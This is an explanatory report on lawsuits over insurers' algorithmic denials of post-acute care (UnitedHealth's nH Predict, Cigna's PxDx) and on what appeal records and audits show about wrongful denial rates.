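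Newer figures suggest that post-acute denials have continued to rise at Humana, a large insurer. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that Humana denied 13.5% of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, more than double its 2022 rate, and 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited these findings in 2026 letters to Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS. They asked Humana to name every AI tool it uses to evaluate care and to say whether its policy still forbids AI to make final denials, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office. They also asked how many notices ending nursing home coverage Humana had sent, how long patients had stayed before receiving one, and how soon patients who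 won an appeal received another. The senators gave Humana until July 28, 2026 to answer.

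## What the lawsuits over algorithmic denials have established

Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over nH Predict and Cigna over PxDx. No court has ruled on whether either program caused wrongful denials. Judges in the Medicare appeals system have reversed individual denials, including some that closely followed nH Predict's estimates, but those judges decide whether a patient qualified for care, not why the insurer refused it. The trial courts have spent three years on preliminary questions, mainly whether federal law leaves these patients any claims and how many of the companies' documents they can see.

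*The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026, Law360) lists all three suits. A fourth suit, about how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans, does not involve algorithms, but it has produced an appeals court ruling that could affect the others.

### Medicare's preemption clause and its appeals requirement

Under the Medicare Act, the federal standards for Medicare Advantage "shall supersede any State law or regulation" for those plans, except for state laws on licensing and solvency. Until December 2003, the clause displaced only state laws that were "inconsistent" with a federal standard. Congress removed that condition, so a state law can now be preempted even if it requires the same thing as Medicare. Judge John Tunheim traced this history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the main ruling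 in the UnitedHealth case.

A "standard" here means a provision of the Medicare statute or a published regulation. Medicare regulations govern how plans decide medical necessity, how quickly they must decide and what notice they must give, so most complaints about a denial concern something a federal standard already covers.

ERISA's preemption clause can displace a state law even where no federal rule covers the subject, but it exempts state insurance regulation. The Medicare clause displaces almost all state insurance regulation, though only where there is a federal standard. A state rule about algorithms in utilization review can therefore bind a fully insured employer plan but probably not a Medicare Advantage plan sold by the same company.

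ERISA turns a state-law suit over a denied benefit into a federal claim for that benefit, as *Davila* confirmed. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit declined to give the Medicare Act that effect, and judges still rely on the decision even though Congress has since widened the Act's preemption clause. So a court hearing a Medicare Advantage case has to consider each state claim separately, and some may survive.

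Medicare patients face a second obstacle because they must exhaust their appeals before suing. If the woman with the broken hip were 70 and in a Medicare Advantage plan, she would have to appeal the refusal of eleven days of care, worth $5,500, all the way to the Medicare Appeals Council. Courts usually expect ERISA plan members to finish their plan's internal appeals too, but those are much shorter.

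The requirement also covers state-law claims that are "inextricably intertwined" with a decision about benefits. A judge can excuse a patient from it if the patient has at least asked the insurer for the benefit. The judge considers whether the suit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause harm that a later payment could not repair, and whether further appeals would be futile.

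### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin entered a hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and had physical therapy in early July. His Medicare Advantage plan then refused further coverage. Someone appealed on his behalf, but the plan did not cover the care he went on to receive. He has since died. UnitedHealth Group admits these facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) but denies nearly everything else his estate alleges.

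The estate sued in November 2023, and by the time Tunheim ruled there were nine plaintiffs. All had sought post-acute care that UnitedHealth eventually refused to cover. Some paid for care themselves and others went without it, and the complaint alleges that patients deteriorated or died as a result. None had finished the appeals. By September 2026 eight plaintiffs remained, and only two, Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner, were suing in their own names. Estates and a family trust represented the others.

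The patients brought seven state-law claims on behalf of themselves and a proposed class. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss all seven, arguing that the patients had not exhausted their appeals and that the Medicare Act preempted the claims.

Tunheim agreed with UnitedHealth that the patients were required to finish the appeals process before suing. They said they were challenging how the company made decisions, not the decisions themselves, but he thought the suit still came from denials of benefits. He excused them from the requirement, partly because patients who had to give up care had suffered harm that money could not undo. The complaint also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. If so, almost nobody could obtain the final decision that the law requires. Tunheim had to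 accept these allegations as true at this stage, so his ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did either thing.

The patients then argued that the preemption clause covers only statutes and regulations, not the contract and injury law that judges have developed. They relied on a 2002 Supreme Court decision about a boat safety law with similar wording. Tunheim rejected the comparison because the boating law refers to "a" law or regulation, while the Medicare Act refers to "any," and because the boating law expressly preserves ordinary lawsuits, which the Medicare Act does not do.

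Of the remaining individual claims, the bad-faith claim failed because a jury would have to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, and Medicare's regulations already govern how plans make coverage decisions. The unjust enrichment claim failed because it depended on what care UnitedHealth should have paid for, which Medicare also determines. Claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California law failed for much the same reason. In a case about pharmacies, the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Tunheim, had let a state fill in the details of a very general Medicare rule. Tunheim found Medicare's rules on medical necessity more specific and thought the state laws would add little beyond a duty to be reasonable.

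Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Both depend on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth told members in this document that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive." Tunheim reasoned that he could decide from the company's own documents whether it had kept that promise, without applying any Medicare standard.

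This is a reasonable distinction, but it may not survive an appeal. Medicare requires a health professional to review medical necessity denials, so a promise that physicians will decide concerns the same subject as a federal rule. But the Supreme Court has drawn a similar line for airlines, whose customers can enforce an airline's own promises but not duties that state law imposes on it. The implied covenant claim is more vulnerable to preemption than the contract claim. In 2014 the Court rejected an implied covenant claim against Northwest Airlines because Minnesota law imposes that duty regardless of what the parties agree.

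UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration. Tunheim refused, but he clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

### The fight over documents

UnitedHealth next tried to limit discovery. In August 2025 it asked the court to divide the process into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians when it denied nursing facility care to the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment in its favor, and the patients would get documents about everyone else only if the court denied that request.

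Splitting discovery into stages would have saved a lot of work if UnitedHealth is right about the facts, but the case would then have depended on the files of about eight people, with little evidence about how the company managed its staff. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the plan in September 2025. She found that the facts about the named plaintiffs and the class were too entangled to separate, and that the parties would end up arguing about which documents belonged in which stage, according to Midpage's summary of her order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

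In its March 2026 order on nH Predict's design and naviHealth's staff incentives, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota remarked that many of the same issues were before it again. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude material from before July 2019, when it says it began using the program. The court included material from 2017 onward so that the patients could compare the company's practices before and after. It also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth, and on government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute care claims.

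The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. UnitedHealth also does not have to produce its overall revenue and profits, internal investigations of its other algorithms, or documents on whether it complied with generally accepted medical standards.

### The filed-rate defense

A contract claim needs a measure of loss, and the patients' main theory is that everyone in the class overpaid. They say they bought a plan in which clinicians would make the decisions, got one in which an algorithm did, and would have paid less had they known. This theory lets them describe one loss for the whole class instead of proving thousands of separate wrongful denials.

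In March 2026, the patients asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare so they could calculate the overpayment. The bids contain the figures behind each plan's premium. UnitedHealth replied in May that it would raise the filed-rate doctrine. This rule, which developed around railroads and utilities, bars courts from awarding damages that amount to refunding part of a price a regulator has approved.

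The patients objected that UnitedHealth had known about their theory since 2023 and had missed the deadline for new defenses by more than a year. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they also cited the same court's 2023 decision, in a case against the insurer Illinois Farmers, that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. It could therefore matter whether Medicare officials knew how UnitedHealth used nH Predict when they approved its bids.

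Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense after a hearing on September 1, 2026, but did not rule on whether it was correct. It is now the twenty-third defense in UnitedHealth's answer.

If the patients seek a refund of premiums, UnitedHealth will argue that a regulator approved the price. But if they seek compensation for particular denials, a judge may have to decide whether the care was necessary, which the Medicare Act preempts. The patients have reserved a second theory, ordinary compensation for breach of the plan's terms, but have not yet had to explain how it would avoid this problem.

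Even if the premium theory succeeds, it will not do much for the people whom the denials hurt most. Suppose a plan charges $40 a month and a jury finds that the broken promise made it worth 5% less. Each member would get $24 for each year. The woman who lost eleven days in a nursing facility would get the same $24 as someone who never filed a claim. But a class of a million members would collect $24 million a year, so the insurer might still take notice. (These figures are invented. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard one for Medicare Part B, and it is hard to say what they overpaid.)

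At the September hearing, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until October 14 to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had not certified a class or set a trial date by then.

### Estate of Barrows v. Humana

Five Humana members, or their estates, sued in Kentucky in December 2023, with some of the same lawyers and largely the same allegations about nH Predict. Sharon Merkley's case is the clearest example of the cycle of denials that Tunheim described. According to the complaint, Humana denied her the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. After another hospital stay a month later, it denied her care five more times.

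At a hearing in April 2025, the members suing Humana conceded that the Medicare Act preempted three of their eight claims, including the one for bad faith. In August the judge dismissed those three and a North Carolina unfair competition claim, and let the other four proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) followed Judge Tunheim on the two contract claims. It rejected Humana's argument that its Evidence of Coverage, which describes itself as "part of our contract with you," was not a contract.

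The Kentucky ruling went further than Tunheim's. It kept the unjust enrichment claim because these members sought refunds of premiums paid for a service they did not get, rather than payment of medical bills. (One sentence of the opinion lists this claim as preempted, but the reasoning and the final order keep it, and both sides have since treated it as surviving.) It kept a fraud claim, on the theory that Humana should have told customers that an algorithm would make coverage decisions. The court also held that members did not need to exhaust their appeals for most of these claims, because they could prove those claims without showing that any particular denial was wrong.

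Humana had a good reply on preemption. Medicare forbids plans to mislead their members and can penalize those that do, so a federal standard already covers what Humana says in its documents. The judge answered that Medicare would never review Humana's conduct because no member completes the appeals process. That does not really answer Humana's argument, since Medicare officials can investigate a plan without waiting for a member to appeal. The Sixth Circuit, which would hear Humana's appeal, has also said that patients may skip the appeals process only if they would otherwise get no review at all. Humana has reserved both arguments.

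Humana also disputes the facts. In the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), it says it did not use nH Predict to deny coverage, and that physicians made every denial individually under Medicare's criteria. It argues that the members cannot sue as a class because the proposed class probably includes millions of people, and at least one named plaintiff, for whom nobody used nH Predict. This might not matter under the premium theory, since a member whose plan broke its promise overpaid whether or not the program was used in her case, but it would matter a great deal if the court required each member to show harm from a denial.

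Discovery in the Humana case is well advanced. By July 2026, Humana had handed over fourteen batches of documents, and the members had subpoenaed naviHealth. Three former naviHealth employees, represented by the members' lawyers, had also produced documents, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). The Kentucky court's July 2026 scheduling order gave the members until October 15 to ask for class certification and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond, with a final reply due in April.

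As part of the agreement on those dates, the members let Humana add a defense that the order does not name. That defense may well be the filed-rate doctrine, since UnitedHealth had announced the same one to the same lawyers a few weeks earlier.

### Estate of Ahmad v. UnitedHealth

The complaint in *Ahmad* alleges that UnitedHealth misled older people into giving up traditional Medicare for its private plans, and describes a 96-year-old cancer survivor who lost her original coverage this way. The estate sued under three California consumer protection laws (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). The trial judge dismissed the case in March 2025 solely because of preemption but acknowledged the "grave issues" it raised, according to a press release in the National Law Review, *Class Action Accuses UnitedHealthcare of Misleading Seniors Into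 Giving Up Medicare Benefits* (2025).

Three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed on July 14, 2026, without oral argument. Their *Memorandum* (2026) is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it applies earlier decisions that do. Under those decisions, a federal standard displaces a state law on the same subject even if the state law only enforces or supplements the federal one, and even if it applies to all businesses and not just insurers. Medicare regulates how plans advertise, so the estate could not sue over misleading advertising. The two companies it sued were not themselves the licensed Medicare Advantage plan, but the same rule covered them because they had been marketing on that plan's behalf.

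The Kentucky fraud claim would probably fail under this approach, since it also concerns what a plan told its customers. The contract claims are harder to predict. *Ahmad* did not include a contract claim, and Tunheim wrote that he could not clearly tell how much the Eighth and Ninth Circuits' tests differ. Members of the same company's plans in California and Kentucky may end up with different rights, even though the same federal clause applies in both states.

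### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The Cigna case concerns people in employer plans, so ERISA governs most of it. The patients sued in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica described PxDx. They say Cigna's physicians used it to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025).

On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

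As in the Medicare cases, the patients benefited from a promise in their plan documents, which said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its medical directors control PxDx. Judges usually defer to an ERISA administrator's reading of the plan, but Drozd called this one an abuse of discretion. In a passage that Hilton (2025) quotes in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he wrote that Cigna's reading would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

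This is the most direct statement any judge has written about automated denials, and it concerns the interpretation of a plan, not its results. Drozd also assumed that the patients' account of PxDx was accurate. Cigna disputes that account, and told Hilton that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that most patients pay nothing extra even when a claim is denied.

The ruling also showed how hard it is for patients to know whether software was involved in a denial. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its medical officers that PxDx had not been used on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The patients called the statement speculative but had no evidence against it, and Drozd found that the three could not sue over PxDx. They had received denials from Cigna and read about the program in the press, but they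 could not check whether it had been used on their claims until the company told the court.

The patients do not appear to have filed a new complaint. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al*, shows that Cigna answered the existing one in May 2025. In August 2026 the parties agreed to drop another plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remained when the parties asked later that month to extend the schedule, under which depositions were to end on September 30 and arguments over class certification the following February (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

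If Dababneh and Rentsch win on fiduciary duty, the court could grant "equitable relief" under ERISA, which could include an order to stop using PxDx in this way or to reconsider old denials. California's unfair competition law allows private plaintiffs to seek restitution and injunctions, but not damages. Neither claim is likely to compensate anyone for an injury.

### What rewriting the documents would change

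| Case | Main claims the courts dismissed | Claims that survived | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* (nH Predict, Medicare Advantage) | Bad faith, unjust enrichment, three claims under state statutes | Contract, implied covenant | Discovery; no class certified as of September 2026 |
| *Barrows* (nH Predict, Medicare Advantage) | Bad faith, three claims under state unfair-practices laws | Contract, implied covenant, unjust enrichment, fraud | Class certification arguments due to run until April 2027 |
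| *Ahmad* (marketing, Medicare Advantage) | All, under three California consumer laws | None | Appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2026 |
| *Kisting-Leung* (PxDx, employer plans) | Unpaid benefits | Fiduciary duty, unfair competition | Two plaintiffs left; no ruling on a class |

The claims that survived in the lawsuits over algorithmic denials depend mostly on what the insurers had told their members. Claims that would have required a court to judge the denials themselves mostly failed. Medicare requires a health professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical necessity denials, but members cannot use state law to enforce that rule, because the rule itself preempts the claim. They can enforce the requirement only if their insurer also promised it.

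An insurer could weaken these claims by changing its plan's wording. UnitedHealth could delete the sentence saying that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, or add that they may use software to help them. People who enrolled afterwards would have no broken promise to sue over, and disclosing the software would also defeat the Kentucky fraud theory. Cigna could define a decision by a medical director to include approving a batch of results from PxDx, which would make it much harder for a judge to call Cigna's reading unreasonable.

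There are some limits. A new document would not affect people who enrolled under the old one, so the current suits would continue. Medicare regulates what plans tell their members, and self-insured employers would have to accept the change to their own plans. A company might also lose customers if it announced that software decides its claims. Medicare's rules on reviewing denials and ERISA's requirement of a full and fair review would still apply, but enforcing them against automated review would then be mostly up to federal agencies.

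An insurer that made no promise about clinicians would be in a better legal position than one that made the promise and mostly kept it. This gives insurers a reason to say less about how they review care, although disclosure rules in some states aim for the opposite.

### What discovery has added

Regulators had published little about nH Predict before these suits, which have added a few facts. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth has told the court when it began using the program, when coordinators stopped using it in prior authorization and which kinds of facility it does not cover. The company's position seems to have shifted. In July 2024, according to Tunheim's opinion, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, although it may have meant only that it did not use the program to deny care. By February 2026 it was explaining how coordinators use the program's estimates to plan their reviews.

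These are a company's own statements, and the documents that could confirm or contradict them are mostly still private. The March 2026 order covers records that no regulator has made public. In the Humana case, the parties agreed to keep some business records confidential and set out a procedure for asking the court to seal filings. The public will probably see the important documents only if lawyers attach them to a motion for class certification or judgment and the judge leaves them unsealed. A settlement before then would keep most of them private.

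## What appeal records and file audits show about wrongful denials

No court has yet heard evidence on how often insurers that use denial algorithms wrongly refuse care. The patients suing UnitedHealth claim an error rate of 90%, but their lawyers took that figure from appeals. Appeal records are the largest public source on denials, and insurers had to publish more of them in 2026 than before. However, they cover only the small minority of denials that someone contested. An audit avoids that problem by reviewing a random sample of denials, but the best one so far covered only one week in June 2019.

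### Where the 90% figure comes from

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that opened the UnitedHealth case accuses the company of denying care with "an AI model that Defendants know has a 90% error rate." The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the phrase in paragraph 1 and gives its basis in paragraph 47, where the patients allege that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials are reversed," either on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. They cite no data and make the allegation "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. They also say that insurers reverse more than 80% of prior authorization denials on appeal, citing a statement by Senator Blumenthal at the 2023 Senate hearing.

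The 90% is therefore an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, then out of 100,000 denials patients would appeal 200 and win 180, or 0.18% of all denials, and nobody would review the other 99,800.

The lawyers took the 0.2% appeal rate from a KFF analysis of Marketplace plans in 2021, where disputes are mostly about bills for care patients have already had, so it does not describe Medicare Advantage either. In Medicare Advantage, patients and their doctors appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

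Nothing in the complaint links the 90% figure to nH Predict. In its September 2026 answer, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegation and fairly objected that it seems to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans. The company did not give its own figure, but an answer does not have to include one.

### How many people appeal, and how often they win

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients and providers appealed about 470,000 of those denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of them at least partly. Appeal and reversal rates varied a lot between companies. Members of CVS plans appealed 19.9% of denials, while members of Kaiser plans, whose doctors mostly work with the insurer, appealed 1.6%. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials,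 and Kaiser reversed 51.0%.

These totals hide the kind of care at issue, because Medicare does not yet require insurers to report denials by service. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) filled part of the gap in June 2026 with two reports on post-acute care, which used June 2024 data from 19 insurers with 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment. The insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing facilities, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes them. The three largest companies refused the two expensive kinds of care more often than most of their peers. Humana's rates were 72% for long-term acute care hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation, against 42% and 41% at the 16 smaller insurers, according to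 MedCity News (2026). (The 72% has also appeared as Humana's rate for rehabilitation, apparently by mistake.)

Since March 2026, a federal rule has also required insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federally run Marketplace to post prior authorization figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first figures, which cover 2025, from 14 large insurers. "Standard" requests are those that are not urgent.

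| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The 2024 and 2025 Medicare Advantage figures in the first row are not comparable, so they don't show that insurers denied more in 2025 or reversed denials less often. Insurers had to post only percentages for 2025, so KFF averaged them, weighting by enrollment, whereas its 2024 analysis counted every request. UnitedHealth has the most members, receives few requests per member and denies an unusually large share of them, so weighting by enrollment raises the overall denial rate. The 2025 reversal figure also leaves out urgent requests.

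A denial rate is a poor guide to an insurer's behavior because it doesn't reflect how many requests the insurer receives per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per Medicare Advantage member and denied 12.8%, Humana received 2.2 and denied 5.8%, and Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. All three therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance's rate is low because it requires permission for many things that it nearly always approves. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a 12.3% denial rate, issued about 36 denials per 100 members.

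Marketplace figures on claims for care already given are quite different. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov denied 19% of in-network claims, or about 85 million. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials (0.3%), and insurers upheld 66% of those. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave, while administrative problems made up 25% and "other" 36%. Some of these denials cost the patient nothing, since an insurer may deny a claim and then pay a new one for the same visit.

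Marketplace customers can take a failed appeal to external review, and at least 5,881 did so for 2024, about one for every 14,500 denied claims. Only some states publish the results. In a study of four of those states described by KFF, external reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they saw and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests, with wide variation between states. Patients who get that far have usually argued the case twice already and kept good records, so these results are some evidence that insurers' internal appeals miss real errors, but they don't show how often typical denials are wrong.

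Many people do not know that they can appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults thought they had this right, and 51% were unsure. Among people with Marketplace coverage, only 34% knew. One in ten insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the previous year had filed a formal appeal.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

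If patients appeal 10% of 1,000 denials and win 80% of the appeals, the insurer reverses 80 denials and upholds 20, and nobody re-examines the other 900. Assuming for now that every appeal was decided correctly, 80 of the 1,000 denials (8%) were wrong if all 900 unexamined denials were right, and 980 (98%) were wrong if all 900 were wrong. The appeals are consistent with any error rate from 8% to 98%.

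If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *o* of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *ao* and *ao* + (1 − *a*). The range has a width of 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate moves the range upward, but only more appeals can narrow it.

The published figures give these ranges:

| Denials | Appealed (*a*) | Reversed on appeal (*o*) | Smallest possible wrong share | Largest possible wrong share |
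|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Critics and defenders of insurers disagree about how many of the 3.6 million unappealed Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 were wrong, and appeal records have no information on them. Critics tend to assume that these denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, which would make about 3.3 million of the year's 4.1 million denials wrong. Defenders prefer to assume that patients let only correct denials stand, which gives about 380,000.

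Denials that are appealed may be wrong more often than those that are not, because a doctor who thinks the insurer has a point is unlikely to spend time on an appeal, and hospital staff will fight hardest for patients they cannot safely send home. But people also give up for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as confusion, illness, or not knowing that they can appeal. A frail patient with nobody to make phone calls may have a strong case. These effects work in opposite directions, and appeal data cannot show how large either one is because they leave out the denials that nobody appealed.

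The assumption that appeals reach the right answer is also doubtful. Several of the patients suing UnitedHealth lost their appeals. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens was in a nursing facility in December 2023 after an episode of dangerously low blood oxygen. She could not walk unaided, eat solid food or speak more than a few words when UnitedHealth ended her coverage. The independent reviewer upheld the decision within a day of UnitedHealth's notice. She went home, fell three days later, and was in the hospital with a brain bleed three days after that. UnitedHealth disputes the lawsuit's account of its decisions, and a bad outcome does not prove that a denial was wrong. But if reviewers sometimes uphold wrongful denials, the true share of denials that were wrongful could be above the top of the range.

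### Why insurers reverse their own denials

Appeal records can also overcount wrongful denials, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made. Suppose a 70-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip, and the hospital requests a nursing facility admission without including the physical therapist's notes. The reviewer sees an X-ray report and a discharge summary describing her as stable, and denies the request. The hospital appeals with the notes, which show that she cannot get out of bed without two people helping, and the plan approves the admission.

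The refusal was defensible based on the documents the reviewer had. But the patient needed the care all along and had to wait for it in a hospital bed. AHIP, the health insurers' main trade association, said the 2026 reports left out this kind of case, according to Healthcare Dive. KFF also acknowledges such cases in its 2024 analysis and its brief on the new metrics. If half of the Medicare Advantage reversals in 2024 came from missing documents, the bottom of the range would fall from 9.3% to about 4.6%.

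Insurers may also concede appeals for tactical reasons. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer disagrees, the result counts against the plan in Medicare's star ratings. An insurer that expects few appeals could deny freely at first and then approve the claims that are appealed. Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans face no such automatic review, and they reverse themselves less often, as one would expect if the outside reviewer makes a difference. A low overturn rate in those markets may mean that insurers are under less pressure to reverse denials, so it is not good evidence of better first decisions.

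Neither explanation fits the post-acute figures very well. The same insurers, facing the same independent reviewers, reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing but 43% for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. For missing paperwork to explain that gap, it would have to be far more common in requests for nursing facilities than in requests for hospitals. Price could explain part of the gap, because reversing a nursing facility denial costs the insurer the least. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term acute care hospital. A patient refused rehabilitation can also often go to a nursing facility instead, which lets the insurer defend its refusal as a choice of setting. A patient refused a nursing facility can usually only go home or to a nursing home bed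 that Medicare does not pay for.

The 95% figure most likely means that many of the appealed denials should not have happened. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that appeals took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more. The patient is usually in the hospital throughout. Even a denial that the insurer reverses can add to the patient's hospital bill, since many plans charge by the day.

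### naviHealth's 97%

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they reviewed themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them, which seems to confirm the 90% claim.

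LeadingAge took this as a measure of how often the contractors' "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong." That repeats the complaint's mistake, since most patients did not appeal. Also, UnitedHealth has told the court that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the month the inspector general studied. If that is true, people refused these admissions without the program, and the 97% reflects on naviHealth's reviewers, training and instructions. That may be worse for the company, because a faulty program is easier to replace.

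The inspector general's figures also cover only admissions, not reviews of patients already in a facility, where nH Predict's role is best documented. LeadingAge says its members submit, on average, two to four further requests per patient to continue care after the first approval.

UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. The other 18 insurers also reversed their denials in about 92% of appeals. For-profit insurers refused 13% of skilled nursing requests, compared with 8% for nonprofits, and the inspector general thought financial incentives might explain part of the difference.

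Insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some insurers told the inspector general that these patients could return to their nursing home and have occasional therapy there. Others said that people with severe cognitive impairment could not take a meaningful part in daily therapy. Either reason may be right for a given patient, but a refusal also saves the plan the cost of a skilled nursing stay, and long-term residents with dementia are among the people least able to appeal.

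### Reopening a random sample

Sampling from all denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids the selection problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (April 2022). It drew a random sample, stratified by insurer size, from every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued between June 1 and June 7, 2019. The sample had 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay a provider. Seventy were ineligible, for instance because they concerned extra benefits that traditional Medicare does not offer, which left 430.

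Coding experts then checked each file against the rule the insurer had cited. In the 162 cases that raised a medical question, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case until they agreed. This procedure favored the insurers, because a single physician could decide for the insurer but three had to agree that the care was necessary.

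The office estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is 1,631 denials for the week, or 84,812 a year if every week were the same. The office also estimated that 18% of payment denials, about 1.5 million a year, were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. Payment denials mostly affect doctors and hospitals rather than patients' access to care.

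Many of the wrongful prior authorization denials came from insurers' internal criteria. One company refused a walker estimated to cost $112 to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another refused an MRI of an injured hand until the patient had an X-ray, though the physicians pointed out that an X-ray may not show damage to muscles and ligaments and that waiting could make the injury worse. In other cases, insurers asked for records they already had. One denied Botox for incontinence, citing missing notes on earlier use of the drug, although the notes were in the file.

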